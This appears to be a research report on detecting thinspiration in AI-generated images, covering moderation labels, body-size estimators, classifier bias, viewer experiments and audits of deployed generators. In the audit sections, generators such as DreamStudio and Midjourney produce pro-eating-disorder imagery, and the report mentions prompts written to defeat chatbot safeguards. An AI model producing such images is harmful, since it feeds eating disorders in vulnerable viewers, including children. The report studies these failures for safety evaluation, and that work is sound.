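Amazon Rekognition, an image-analysis service from Amazon's cloud division AWS, has a label called "Emaciated Bodies" in its "Visually Disturbing" category. AWS (2019) introduced the category with examples such as wounds and corpses, but did not mention emaciation. The label existed by October 2020, when AWS's *Amazon Rekognition adds support for six new content moderation categories* listed it alongside corpses, hanging, air crashes and explosions.

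AWS (2024) then added 26 labels and a third level to the hierarchy. According to AWS's *Testing Content Moderation version 7 and transforming the API response*, "Emaciated Bodies" is now in a group called "Death and Emaciation" with one other label, "Corpses". Self-harm is in a separate branch, under graphic violence. Most company policies group eating disorders with self-harm, so a customer who enforced such a policy with Amazon's self-harm label alone would get no warning about an emaciated body.

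The grouping makes sense for advertisers and broadcasters, who want to keep upsetting pictures away from their brands. It fits thinspiration badly, because the people who share these images find them attractive. A model trained mostly on disturbing pictures may therefore miss them.

Amazon seems to have published no accuracy figures for the label. Its 2019 announcement reported a 68% lower false-positive rate and a 36% lower false-negative rate, but only for nudity and suggestive content. According to AWS's *detect moderation labels*, the service returns only labels with at least 50% confidence unless the customer chooses another minimum. A developer who wants to combine an emaciation score below 50% with other evidence would have to lower that minimum. The label's existence also doesn't mean that any image generator uses it.

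Hive, another company that sells moderation software, has a similar class. Hive's *Visual Moderation* says the class covers people and animals so underweight that they look ill or severely malnourished, for example with ribs, hip bones or facial bones clearly visible through the skin. It excludes skinny or underweight people who appear healthy, and muscular people with little body fat. The class includes drawings and animations as well as photographs, which is useful for a filter that checks generated pictures.

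The beach photo of a smiling, very thin woman could fit either of Hive's two lists. Her prominent bones suggest she belongs in the emaciated class, but her cheerful pose might make her "appear healthy". Most thinspiration is less ambiguous and would pass the filter, since most of the examples Talbot and colleagues coded showed no protruding ribs or hip bones.

### Estimating body mass from a photograph

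A developer who wanted to catch less extreme thinness could try estimating body size. The most direct method is regression, in which a neural network learns to predict a number from an image. The number is usually body mass index (BMI), a person's weight divided by the square of their height.

Early studies had very little data. Pantanowitz, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Estimation of Body Mass Index from Photographs using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, had only 161 participants, so they reduced each photograph to a silhouette to give the network less irrelevant detail to learn from. Their BMI estimates for new pictures correlated strongly with the true values, but a silhouette also discards facial expression, visible bones and any text.

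Manichand, Deuber and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Scale*, used 84,963 smartphone pictures from 25,353 people in a commercial weight-loss programme. Participants reported their height and weight, and each picture came with a photograph of their scales that human referees checked. The researchers measured the average percentage error:

average error = (1/n) × Σ (|estimate − true value| / true value) × 100%

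The error was 7.9% for full-body pictures, 9.1% for the upper body and 11.1% for the face alone. On a collection of social media pictures the network had never seen, the full-body error rose to 13.4%, compared with 23.1% for a smaller network. Further training on pictures from that collection cut the larger network's error to 8.6%, so a company would probably need to retrain an estimator on generated images before using it on them.

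An average error of 7.9% causes many mistakes near a cut-off. Suppose a filter blocks anyone whose estimated BMI is below a set limit, and the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero. The filter would miss about 13% of people whose true BMI was 10% below the limit, and would wrongly flag about 18% of those whose true BMI was 10% above it. With the 13.4% error, those figures would be about 25% and 29%.

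Results for very thin people could be worse still. Manichand and colleagues trained their network to minimise squared error, so its best guess is an average. If pictures that look alike come equally from people at 80 and 100 on some scale of body size, the network should predict 90 for all of them. This pulls estimates for unusually thin people towards the middle, and a weight-loss programme presumably attracts few such people whose pictures could correct the problem.

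Pose and framing also limit which images an estimator can measure. Before training, Manichand and colleagues automatically removed 16% of their pictures, mostly because the person took up too little of the frame, but also because of unusual poses or camera angles. Thinspiration often uses such poses or shows only part of the body, so an estimator that accepts only standard full-body pictures would give no estimate for many thinspiration images. The researchers didn't test close-ups of a stomach or hips.

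The study also didn't report errors by sex or skin tone. In the dataset, 49% of the pictures or people were labelled female, 9% were labelled male and 42% had no reported gender. The researchers warn that this imbalance may affect performance.

More elaborate methods estimate fat as well as overall size. *Beyond BMI* (2026) describes a system that predicts body-fat percentage and fat distribution from front and side views. Its developers first trained it on flat projections of MRI scans, with measurements from a medical scanner as the correct answers. An output classifier usually has only one view. The person in a generated picture also has no true weight or fat percentage to compare with the estimate, so the software can at best predict what a real person who looked like that would weigh.

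### Fitting a 3D body

Another approach estimates shape by fitting a three-dimensional model to the person in the picture. *Accurate 3D Body Shape Regression using Metric and Semantic Attributes* (Choutas, Müller and colleagues, 2022) introduces SHAPY, a system that does this with a mesh of 10,475 points. One set of numbers controls the mesh's body shape and another controls its pose, so the software can put the estimated body into a standard pose and measure the waist or hips.

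Many older systems learned from the positions of joints, which people can easily mark on a photograph. But joints stay in roughly the same place when a person gains or loses weight, so their positions reveal little about body size. To compensate, developers made the systems favour typical shapes, which biased the results towards an average body. Systems that use the body's outline may inflate the body to fill loose clothing, so they could greatly overestimate the size of a thin person in a baggy jumper.

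Choutas and colleagues collected photographs and measurements of fashion models from agency websites. They also asked 15 people to rate each body from 1 to 5 on 15 descriptions, such as "slim waist" or "broad shoulders". During training, SHAPY was penalised when the descriptions predicted from its mesh differed from the average ratings. The version trained with these ratings and no measurements did best in validation. Ordinary people's judgements may therefore be enough to teach software about body shape, which would make training data for a thinness detector easier to collect.

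The team tested SHAPY on 1,762 photographs of 25 people whose bodies they had scanned. Its average error was 6.9 cm at the waist and 5.7 cm at the hips. Six older systems had waist errors between 7.5 and 30.9 cm. But an outline-based system beat SHAPY on a different test with tight sports clothing.

The training data was obviously biased towards the body types that fashion agencies hire. The researchers reduced this bias by selecting at most three models from each combination of height and weight, which cut the number of models from 4,419 to 1,185. SHAPY still performed poorly on larger bodies. This might not matter much when a thinspiration filter checks images of thin people, but the results would be less reliable for before-and-after pairs and for pictures of fat people used as deterrents.

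The main results combine men and women and don't break down errors by skin tone. A separate experiment predicted people's ratings from 3D bodies with 75% accuracy for men and 69% for women. It used scans instead of photographs, so it isn't evidence of how well a filter would work for either group.

### Sorting bodies into types

Pinterest, the image-sharing site, sorts bodies into ranges rather than measuring them precisely. According to Axios' *Pinterest taps AI to give bigger bodies more visibility* (2023), the company first reviewed thousands of images of varied people manually, then used neural networks to extend the work to the rest of its collection. Pinterest said the system works from various angles, even when only part of a body is visible. Social Media Today reports that the system covers more than 3.5 billion images.

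Pinterest (2024) lets people who search for women's fashion or wedding ideas choose between four body type ranges, with the aim of showing users a wider variety of bodies. Pinterest consulted an American fat-acceptance organisation and several advocates during development.

Pinterest's system suggests that classifying bodies is practical for a large image service. But its four broad ranges are too coarse for a safety filter, since the thinnest one presumably contains many ordinary fashion pictures. Mistakes are also less serious in search, where a misclassified picture may make someone's results slightly worse, whereas an output classifier would withhold the picture altogether.

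### Filters already treat bodies unequally

A body detector added to a filter would probably make more errors for some groups than for others, as filters for nudity and "racy" content already do. For a 2023 Guardian investigation, the data scientist Gianluca Mauro tested a Microsoft classifier on photos of himself. GIJN's *Tips for Investigating Algorithm Harm — and Avoiding AI Hype* reports that a picture of him shirtless in long trousers scored 22% for raciness, and that the score rose to 97% when he put on a bra.

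The test kept the person and the rest of the outfit the same, so the effect of the bra is unusually clear. But it included only one man, so it can't show how often women's pictures get higher scores. Mauro and the reporter Hilke Schellmann also found that algorithms suppressed pictures of pregnant bellies and explainers about women's health.

In a larger audit, *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) measured how often three nudity filters flagged images from two collections. They treated both collections as safe, so every flag counted as a false alarm. The filters were LAION's detector, the Stable Diffusion checker and NSFW-CNN, a neural network that sorts pictures into categories such as pornography and drawings. One collection, GCC, came from loosely filtered web pages, and the other, MSCOCO, mostly shows everyday scenes.

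| Filter | GCC, women | GCC, men | MSCOCO, women | MSCOCO, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's detector | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| Stable Diffusion checker | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| NSFW-CNN | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

On GCC, LAION's detector flagged pictures of women about 28 times as often as pictures of men. When the researchers covered parts of the images to see what affected the score, they found that the detector relied heavily on women's faces. In one picture it responded to a woman's face even though a man beside her had much more skin exposed. On a control set of 11,685 pictures without people, it made only one mistake.

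All three filters also flagged lighter-skinned people more often than darker-skinned people, but the collections contained about eight times as many pictures of the lighter-skinned group. LAION's detector flagged 12.3% of GCC pictures of people aged about 15 to 29, compared with 3.5% for those aged 30 to 64. The Stable Diffusion checker's error rate was highest for children, at 9.1%, and many of the pictures showed babies in nappies or without clothes.

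These biases could make a nudity filter seem better at catching thinspiration than it is, because it may block some pictures for showing young women and let through equivalent pictures of men. Leu and colleagues didn't test this. They measured only false alarms, because they had no reliable collection of explicit images for counting misses.

The bias against women varies between classifiers. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) tested three classifiers on artistic nudes. Two wrongly flagged women more often than men, at 8.3% against 5.5% and 7.7% against 4.5%. The third flagged far more art overall, but at similar rates for women (35.0%) and men (35.7%).

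*Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) ran a nudity detector on generated people to compare how often generators sexualise women and men of different races. A higher rate for one group could come from more revealing pictures, bias in the detector, or both, so the comparison needs human labels as a check. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), four workshop participants examined a hypothetical filter for sexually explicit images and warned that it could associate queer bodies with sex regardless of context. They described risks they recognised but didn't measure error rates. None of these studies reports error rates by body size, so we don't know whether today's nudity filters treat thin and fat people differently.

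### Four difficult pictures

The following table shows what a detector for severe emaciation, with a definition like Hive's, would probably do and what the right decision would be under Ofcom's approach to eating-disorder content.

| Picture | Detector's likely answer | Right decision |
|---|---|---|
| A thin fashion model who looks healthy | Pass | Usually pass, but block if the picture presents extreme thinness as a goal |
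| A news photograph of famine | Block | Pass, perhaps with a warning |
| A person with atypical anorexia | Pass | Pass a neutral portrait, but block a picture that promotes their restriction |
| A before-and-after pair that celebrates weight loss | Pass, unless one of the bodies is emaciated | Usually block |

A detector strict enough to catch glamorous thinspiration would also block ordinary fashion pictures. The visible difference between the two may be a slogan or a pose that displays bones, and measuring the waist would detect neither.

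The famine photograph is a harder problem because a starving person would probably get a higher emaciation score than a thin model in a thinspiration picture. Any threshold low enough to block the model would then also block the famine victim. To tell the two apart, the developer needs other information, such as signs of a medical or humanitarian setting. A synthetic famine picture could mislead people about a real famine, but that calls for a policy on fake news images.

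The detector would correctly pass a neutral portrait of a person with atypical anorexia, but only because the person doesn't look underweight. It would also pass a picture that presented their fasting as an achievement. Measuring thinness more accurately wouldn't help, because the harm comes from how the picture presents fasting, not from the person's size.

Body-size estimation might help most with before-and-after pairs. Software could estimate each body separately and compare the two. If each estimate had an independent error of about 10%, the error in the comparison would be about 14% (10% × √2), so only large differences would stand out. Errors shared by both pictures, perhaps because of similar clothes or camera angles, would partly cancel. Manichand and colleagues suggest that pictures from several points in time could improve estimates of relative change. Their participants had taken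 the photographs to track weight loss, so the collection could supply realistic test pairs.

A change in size would still not be enough to decide whether to block the pictures. The second picture might show someone after illness or childbirth, and a pair in the opposite order might show recovery from anorexia, though Ofcom warns that even recovery pictures can be harmful.

### Objections to measuring bodies

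A thinness detector can stigmatise the people it is meant to protect. Someone who is very thin because of cancer might ask a generator to edit a family photograph and be told it refused because their body is "disturbing". Such a message is more likely if the filter puts emaciation in the same category as corpses and the company shows users the category's name. A more neutral name would help, but the person still couldn't make a picture that other people can.

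Errors would also fall repeatedly on the same people. A naturally thin person might be refused almost every time they used their own photograph, which the average false-alarm rate would not show. *Queering the Audits* describes a related problem for queer creators, who can't easily contest a removal when a platform won't explain what triggered it. A company that measures thinness would need to explain its refusals and let people appeal, and it should check its error rates for thin people separately.

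Estimating a person's weight from an uploaded photograph may produce information about their health, a privacy concern that doesn't arise when the person is wholly invented. Choutas and colleagues warn that estimating body shape without consent can invade privacy, and SHAPY's licence forbids its use for surveillance. The training data is also sensitive. More than 900,000 people had submitted photographs to the weight-loss programme that Manichand and colleagues studied, but only 25,353 agreed to research use, on condition that nobody published their images.

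Estimating size can also lead to guessing at illness. *FairLens* (2026) gave vision-language models real photographs of faces with questions about hiring, law and healthcare. When the answer wasn't in the photograph, the models should have declined to answer, but they routinely inferred illness and other facts from the face. The weakest did so on 99% of these questions. A filter built on such a model should check whether bones are prominent and whether the picture celebrates them, rather than whether the person has anorexia, which would invite a guess.

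### Size as one signal among several

These objections are strongest against a filter that blocks any image of a thin body. A filter could instead combine a size estimate with the user's request, any text in the picture and the way the picture presents the body. Chancellor and colleagues' classifier for Tumblr posts worked better with both images and tags than with either alone, which somewhat supports this idea.

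A simple calculation shows why the combination matters. For each sign, divide how often it appears in thinspiration by how often it appears in other pictures. If the signs are independent, then:

final odds = starting odds × ratio for size × ratio for request × ratio for text

Suppose one generated picture is thinspiration for every 1,000 that aren't, and that extreme thinness is 5 times as common in thinspiration as elsewhere. Extreme thinness alone raises the odds to 1 to 200, or a probability of about 0.5%. If the request also contains a phrase that is 20 times as common in requests for thinspiration, the probability rises to about 9%. Adding a slogan that is 50 times as common would raise it to about 83%. These numbers are invented, and the true probability would be lower because real signs overlap, since people who ask for thinspiration usually get thin bodies. Thinness would still be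 weak evidence by itself and more useful in combination with other signs.

The filter also shouldn't treat an average or large body as proof that a picture is safe. Otherwise it would let through many before-and-after pairs, pictures of fat people used as deterrents, and pictures of ordinary bodies with slogans that promote fasting. A clear pro-eating-disorder request or slogan should be able to trigger a block at any body size.

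When someone asks a generator to make a real person thinner, the company can act on the request alone, without estimating the person's weight or storing a score. It could then estimate body size only in finished pictures whose requests give no clue, and have a guard model check those with high scores more closely instead of refusing them automatically.

AWS lets customers train their own moderation labels, so a developer could create one for thinspiration instead of relying on "Emaciated Bodies". Training it would still require the same variety of harmful and harmless pictures as a good test set.

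## Experiments on viewers: which images do harm

Before a company can train a filter for thinspiration, it has to decide which pictures are harmful enough to block. Experiments show that pictures of idealised bodies make many people feel worse about their own bodies within minutes. Both extreme pictures and ordinary fitness and fashion pictures can have this effect. The evidence that looking at such pictures causes eating disorders is much weaker.

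### A few minutes of looking

In a typical experiment, researchers ask people how they feel about their bodies, show them pictures and then ask again. In *Does Exposure to Thin Ideal Bodies Increase Self-Disgust?*, Rabarbari, Ascione and colleagues (2026) showed 59 young women 15 photographs of thin women in bikinis, underwear or sportswear, for ten seconds each. None of the participants had a history of eating disorders. Their average body satisfaction fell from 5.82 to 5.47 on a nine-point scale. The researchers treat this result as an upper bound because they had no control group and told the women to compare themselves with each photograph.

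The instructions viewers receive probably affect how much an image harms them. McLean, Paxton and Wertheim (2014), in *Experimental effects of exposure to media images in adolescent girls*, showed ten media images to 140 schoolgirls. Girls who answered questions comparing themselves with the pictures ended up less satisfied with their bodies than girls who answered questions about the pictures' design.

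Stronger experiments randomly assign people to see either idealised bodies or something else. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, often report the difference between the groups as Hedges' g:

g ≈ (average for the idealised-image group − average for the other group) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much people's scores vary, and the full formula for g adds a small correction for sample size. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of −0.61 for body image means the average person who saw idealised bodies felt worse about their own body than about 73% of the other group.

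In *Social media, body image, and the question of causation*, De Valle and colleagues (2021) pooled experiments on social media pictures. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Social Media Exposure to Upward Comparison*, McComb and colleagues looked more generally at upward comparison, which is comparison with people who seem superior in some way.

| Meta-analysis | Comparison | Participants | Effect on body image (g) |
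|---|---|---|---|
| De Valle and colleagues | Idealised bodies against content unrelated to appearance | 3,816 | −0.61 |
| De Valle and colleagues | Idealised bodies against other pictures of people's appearance | 2,641 | −0.68 |
| De Valle and colleagues | Idealised bodies with riskier against less risky captions, comments and other context | 3,482 | −0.12 |
| McComb and colleagues | Upward comparison against downward comparison or a control | 7,679 across all outcomes | −0.31 |

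The effects that de Valle and colleagues found shrank when they removed outliers, so −0.61 may overstate the typical effect. Context had a small effect, which also matters for filters. A caption can reveal why someone posted a picture, but the body in the picture seems to cause most of the harm by itself. A slogan that urges people to starve could still matter more than an ordinary caption.

Many harmful images would look unremarkable to a moderator. An older meta-analysis, *The effect of experimental presentation of thin media images on body satisfaction*, found that people felt worse after seeing thin models than after seeing average-size models, plus-size models or objects. *'Fitspiration' posts may do more harm than good for young adults* (Gruest and Walter, 2026) found similar harm from fitspiration in 26 studies of 6,111 people aged 18 to 33, who typically saw 10 to 100 images or videos.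 Fitspiration worsened their body image and mood, and strengthened their motivation to diet and exercise, sometimes to an unrealistic degree.

### Which viewers are most affected

The older meta-analysis found stronger effects in people under 19 and in people whose concerns about thinness are easily triggered by pictures. Gruest and Walter found broadly consistent effects across gender, age and body size, but their participants were all adults and mostly women. How much people compare themselves with others may matter more than demographics. *Self-comparison with influencers but not general Instagram use* (2025) found that 327 college women's reactions to different bodies varied with how much they compared themselves with influencers, but not with how much they used Instagram overall.

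For ethical reasons, few experiments expose people with eating disorders to thinspiration. Schönhals, Lalk and Vocks (2026), in *Fitspiration, Thinspiration, Body Positivity, and Body Neutrality Contents on Image‐Based Social Media*, instead tracked what women saw in everyday life. For a week, 62 women who reported having anorexia or bulimia and 81 women without an eating disorder filled in a questionnaire after using social media, recording the kinds of content they had seen and how they felt.

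On a 100-point scale, body dissatisfaction was 5.8 points higher when a woman had just seen thinspiration and 2.9 points higher when she had just seen fitspiration. These effects are small (0.26 and 0.13 standard deviations). Women with eating disorders lost more self-esteem after thinspiration than the other women did, but body dissatisfaction rose by similar amounts in both groups. Sadness rose more among the women with eating disorders, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The study may have been too small to detect other differences between the groups.

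The groups differed more in how often they saw this content. Women with eating disorders reported thinspiration in 31.6% of their social media sessions, compared with 12.6% for the others. They also reported more sessions, which brings their total to roughly 5.6 sessions with thinspiration a week, compared with 1.8. Even if each exposure affected both groups equally, the women with eating disorders would experience the effect about three times as often.

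These results are correlations because the researchers didn't control what anyone saw. Comparing each woman with herself rules out lasting differences between people as the explanation, but a woman who already felt bad about her body that day may have been more likely to look for thinspiration or to notice it.

### From feeling worse to becoming ill

The experiments measure a temporary drop in body satisfaction after three minutes, not whether viewers develop eating disorders. Researchers consider lasting body dissatisfaction a major risk factor for eating disorders, so it's plausible that frequent exposure to idealised bodies contributes to illness. But a temporary drop may carry much less risk than years of dissatisfaction.

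The evidence on eating is mixed. Schönhals and colleagues asked participants every evening about behaviours such as restricting food or following strict food rules, and found no link between these behaviours and the thinspiration or fitspiration participants had seen. Gruest and Walter found stronger motivation to diet, but people don't always act on that motivation. Bonfanti, Melchiori and colleagues (2025), in *The association between social comparison in social media, body image concerns*, reported a correlation of 0.36 between comparing oneself with others online and symptoms of eating disorders. The comparisons could cause the symptoms, but people who are already ill may compare themselves more.

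Studies that follow people over time can help establish whether social media use or poor body image came first. De Valle and colleagues pooled ten samples with 5,177 people and found a correlation of only about −0.08 between social media use and body image over time, so social media use accounted for less than 1% of the variation in body image. These studies measured social media use in general, including messages from friends and videos unrelated to appearance, so they could easily understate the effect of thinspiration. They also didn't measure whether anyone developed an eating disorder.

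People who have been ill describe a stronger influence. Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people* reports on interviews with 31 British adults with current or past eating disorders. Some had gone online for recovery content and ended up in repetitive cycles of weight-loss videos and beauty posts. Interviews can show how pictures might make an illness worse, but not how often this happens or whether the person would have become just as ill anyway.

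### Bodies that never existed

On 4 October 2026 the BBC reported on the spread of very thin AI-generated people in social media feeds. SmarterArticles' *AI Models and Body Image* (2026) recounts the BBC's interview with Mia Perumal, a 19-year-old student who has recovered from an eating disorder. Perumal had seen girls as young as 12 ask in the comments how to get bodies like those in the pictures.

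In August 2026 the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle also found more than 11 TikTok accounts with AI-generated before-and-after weight-loss clips tied to a fitness app, according to Polskie Radio's *Fake AI 'weight-loss transformations' flood social media, targeting young women, researchers say* (2026). These reports show that such images exist and that some children think the people in them are real, but they don't show how common the images are or how they affect viewers.

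The experiments pooled by de Valle and colleagues can't settle whether generated images harm viewers as much as photographs do. *Examining the availability/findability of stimuli employed in social media and body image* notes that the team finished searching for studies in February 2021, before the current image generators existed. Viewers who think a generated person is real will presumably react as they would to a photograph. Generated bodies could even do more harm, because retouching starts from a real body while a generator can produce proportions that nobody has. But people who know a picture is synthetic might find it easier to dismiss.

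More direct evidence comes from *When the AI Self Becomes the Ideal Self*, a review of eight studies of people viewing AI and augmented-reality images of themselves. The review linked idealised images to distress about appearance, while realistic ones had neutral or even protective effects. This matters for generators that can edit a user's own photograph, because the person in the thinner picture is then as similar to the viewer as possible.

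*Impact of artificial intelligence-generated self-images on children's body image development* surveyed 302 children in Mexico. Average body satisfaction was 3.0 among those with low exposure to generative AI and 2.1 among those with high exposure. Exposure accounted for about 9% of the variation in satisfaction, far more than de Valle and colleagues found for social media use. But this was a single survey, and children who dislike how they look may be more eager to make better-looking pictures of themselves.

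### Would a label help?

Labelling pictures as AI-generated or retouched is an appealing alternative to blocking them because it leaves people free to make and share what they like, but it can only help if people apply the labels. Axios reporters reviewed dozens of AI-generated fitness influencers and body transformations for *The body image battle is real in 2026* (2026), and many had no label.

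A label also has to change how viewers feel, but a viewer can know that a body is fake and still want to look like it. Perumal doubted that a label would change those feelings, telling the BBC that "eating disorders don't really listen to rationality."

Some experiments suggest that giving viewers more information than a label can help. In a test with 265 women, posts that put an idealised picture beside an unedited version of the same content increased the women's appreciation of their own bodies (*The "ideal versus real" social media posts increase female adults' body appreciation*, 2026). But an "AI-generated" label doesn't show the viewer a realistic body, and for an invented person there is no unedited original to show.

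In a study presented at an Australian eating-disorders conference, Caruana, Wertheim and colleagues (2019) gave some of their 144 participants a short lesson on social media before showing them objectified pictures of women. Body dissatisfaction rose less in this group than among women who saw the same pictures after a general video about Instagram. A short label beneath a picture conveys much less than a lesson, so this result doesn't show that labels would work.

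### Harm without a clear threshold

If fitspiration does about half as much harm as thinspiration but people see it more often, it could do as much harm overall. The figures from Schönhals and colleagues allow a rough estimate. Multiply the number of sessions in which women saw each kind of content by the associated rise in body dissatisfaction:

| | Thinspiration | Fitspiration |
|---|---|---|
| Women without an eating disorder | 1.8 sessions × 5.8 points ≈ 11 | 4.9 sessions × 2.9 points ≈ 14 |
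| Women with anorexia or bulimia | 5.6 sessions × 5.8 points ≈ 32 | 9.3 sessions × 2.9 points ≈ 27 |

On this estimate, a perfect thinspiration filter would leave more than half of the weekly total for women without an eating disorder, and nearly half for women with one. The estimate assumes that the pictures caused the dissatisfaction and that the effects of separate sessions add up.

Some evidence suggests that the effects add up over short periods. McComb and colleagues describe an experiment by Midgley and colleagues in which people browsed their own feeds and rated themselves after each post. The small negative effects accumulated, and people's mood and self-esteem had fallen by the end of the session. The effects over months are less clear. The psychologist Jasmine Fardouly, whose team found harmful effects after about a minute and a half of idealised content, told Medianet (2023) that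 any cumulative effect still had to be measured. The tiny long-term correlation with social media use suggests that much of the effect may fade.

An output classifier scores one picture at a time, but the harm depends partly on how many pictures someone sees. A user could generate 50 slim, idealised bodies in an evening, each scoring well below any sensible threshold for blocking. Lowering the threshold enough to stop them would also block much fashion and sports imagery. The studies also give no sign of a natural gap between harmless and harmful pictures where a company could set the threshold.

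### Block the extremes and change the defaults

A threshold can still be useful when harm rises gradually. Each drink makes driving more dangerous, but a legal alcohol limit still prevents deaths. Similarly, a filter could allow milder images and block pictures that present emaciation as a goal or carry slogans promoting starvation. Few people have a legitimate need for the blocked pictures, and people with eating disorders seem to encounter them most.

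Aiming a filter at the most extreme bodies makes sense as a way to limit false alarms, but it's less clear that those bodies do the most harm. The experiments mostly compare conventionally thin or fit bodies with neutral content, and don't measure how harm changes as a body becomes more emaciated. Many viewers may find an emaciated body repellent and a slim one enviable, while someone with anorexia may react differently. A filter aimed at the extremes would therefore do more to protect people who are already vulnerable than to improve body image in general.

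Some of the milder pictures are what generators produce when the user doesn't specify a body. In 2024 The Washington Post asked Midjourney, DALL-E and Stable Diffusion for pictures of a beautiful woman, and every picture showed a thin woman, SmarterArticles reports. A University of Toronto team then coded 300 images of athletes and non-athletes from the same three generators. The athletes were far more likely than the non-athletes to have very low body fat and highly defined muscles, according to the university's *New KPE study investigates the ideal body, according to AI*. Members of the team call these body standards exaggerated and probably impossible in *How AI's distorted body ideals could contribute to body dysmorphia* (Thibodeau, Sabiston and Gollish, 2026).

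A developer could change these defaults without blocking anything. Castellanos Silva and Steins (2023), in *Social media and body dissatisfaction in young adults*, showed 226 people three minutes of Instagram pictures. Body dissatisfaction rose among those who saw conventional beauty ideals and fell among those who saw a variety of bodies. The benefit may be smaller in everyday life, where Schönhals and colleagues found no improvement in body dissatisfaction after women saw content promoting acceptance of all bodies. Even if the alternatives made no one feel better, a generator that showed fewer idealised bodies would avoid some harm.

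Generating varied body sizes by default wouldn't stop someone who explicitly asks for thinspiration, so it can't replace a filter. But it is easier to test, because nobody has to decide whether a picture is harmful. A developer could generate thousands of images of people from requests that don't mention body size, then compare the range of bodies with that of the population. Body-size estimators would be more useful here than in a filter, since random errors largely cancel out in an average. But estimators also tend to rate very thin people as closer to average size than they are, and averaging wouldn't remove that error, so people would still need to check a sample by eye.

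## Tests and audits of deployed systems

Outsiders can't usually examine the filter inside a commercial image generator, but anyone can send the generator requests and look at what it returns. In tests like this, several products have produced pro-eating-disorder imagery. However, these tests measure the whole system rather than the filter alone, and the most relevant one dates from 2023.

### The 2023 test of three generators

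The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that campaigns against harmful online content, tested OpenAI's DALL-E, Midjourney, and DreamStudio (Stability AI's website for Stable Diffusion). Its researchers wrote 20 prompts based on eating-disorder research and forums, and gave all 20 to each generator. Some prompts named anorexia, while others asked for very thin bodies or body parts. CCDH judged 19 of the 60 resulting sets of images (32%) harmful. The harmful sets included pictures of women with prominent ribs and hip bones, and three of the 19 carried a warning.

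| Generator | Harmful sets out of 20 | Share harmful | 95% confidence interval | Highest possible recall of the output classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E | 2 | 10% | 3% to 30% | 90% |
| Midjourney | 6 | 30% | 15% to 52% | 70% |
| DreamStudio | 11 | 55% | 34% to 74% | 45% |

News reports often quoted a higher figure, 41%, but that covers all 180 responses in the study. Chatbots wrote 120 of those, half of them in reply to prompts designed to defeat the chatbots' safeguards.

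The confidence intervals show how much chance could have affected each result. They come from Wilson's formula, where p is the share of harmful sets, n is the number of prompts and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With only 20 prompts, the intervals are wide. The difference between DALL-E and DreamStudio is still unlikely to be due to chance, since a gap that large would appear in fewer than 1% of tests if both had the same underlying failure rate. The difference between DALL-E and Midjourney could easily be due to chance.

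The intervals don't account for problems with the test itself. CCDH chose the prompts deliberately, and several differ by only a word or two. It doesn't explain exactly what made a picture harmful, or report how many people judged each set, how often they agreed or how many pictures a set contained. If each picture has a 10% chance of being harmful, a set of four will contain at least one harmful picture 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴), so a generator that returns more pictures per request looks worse.

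As with any test of a whole system, we can't tell which stage kept the other 41 sets harmless. But the results put an upper limit on how well each output classifier worked on these prompts. DreamStudio delivered 11 harmful sets out of 20, so its classifier blocked at most 9, and its recall was between zero and 45%. For DALL-E the range is zero to 90%, which is too wide to be useful.

### How the companies replied

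A Washington Post columnist repeated the CCDH test and got even more harmful responses, probably because generators give different results each time. Gulf News' *AI is acting 'pro-anorexia' and tech companies aren't stopping it* reproduces the column, including the companies' replies.

Stability AI said it had added prompts about eating disorders to its filters. Five days later, DreamStudio still made pictures for two prompts that named anorexia. A list of banned words could have stopped both, so the difficulty of judging bodies in images does not explain these failures.

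OpenAI replied that its systems "cannot always detect intent, even when prompts carry subtle signals", while Midjourney never replied. OpenAI's explanation is true of a request for a slim woman on a beach, but many of CCDH's prompts weren't subtle.

The companies also had very different rules. OpenAI explicitly banned content that promotes eating disorders, Midjourney only told users to avoid shocking or disturbing pictures, and CCDH found Stability AI's policy unclear. OpenAI did best, but three companies are too few to show that its explicit ban was the reason.

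CCDH also looked at an eating-disorder forum with more than 500,000 users, where people shared AI-generated thinspiration and recommended generators to one another. One user looked forward to making personalised images once the generators got better at faces, and they have since improved considerably.

### Tests of newer generators

Nobody seems to have published a full repeat of the CCDH image test on current generators. The closest substitute is a study of other health harms, *Evaluation of Generative Artificial Intelligence Safeguards Against the Creation of Images*, by Chu, Modi and colleagues (2026). In May 2025 they tested ten image applications with prompts that promoted tanning beds, vaping, teenage smoking and drinking during pregnancy, or that stigmatised overweight people. They wrote ten versions of each prompt and submitted each version twice.

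Of the 1,000 submissions, 52% produced a harmful picture. The rate ranged from 0% for ChatGPT to 98% for Reve, a newer generator. The stigmatising pictures are the most relevant here because people can use images of fat bodies as deterrents to eating. Three of the companies also appeared in CCDH's test:

| Company | CCDH, 2023: eating-disorder prompts | Chu and colleagues, 2025: all health prompts | Chu and colleagues, 2025: prompts stigmatising overweight people |
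|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Midjourney | 30% | 65% | 60% |
| Stability AI | 55% | 89% | 100% |

The companies rank in the same order each time, but the prompts were different, so the table can't show whether any company improved or got worse. ChatGPT's zero failure rate is also based on only 20 stigmatising prompts, and a system with a true failure rate of 15% could produce that result by luck.

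Stability AI's 100% is more informative. All 20 submissions produced a harmful picture, so any output classifier it was running blocked none of them. The same was true of Flux, another generator in the study.

The two reviewers agreed on 97% of their classifications, far more often than the people who labelled pro-eating-disorder posts did. But they judged each picture together with a prompt that openly asked for something harmful. They would probably have agreed less if they had seen only the picture, which is the only input to many output classifiers.

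Chu and colleagues also sent each application harmless prompts to check for overblocking, and eight of the ten answered every one. However, these control prompts left out the health topic entirely, so an application could pass this check and still refuse to make a respectful portrait of a fat person.

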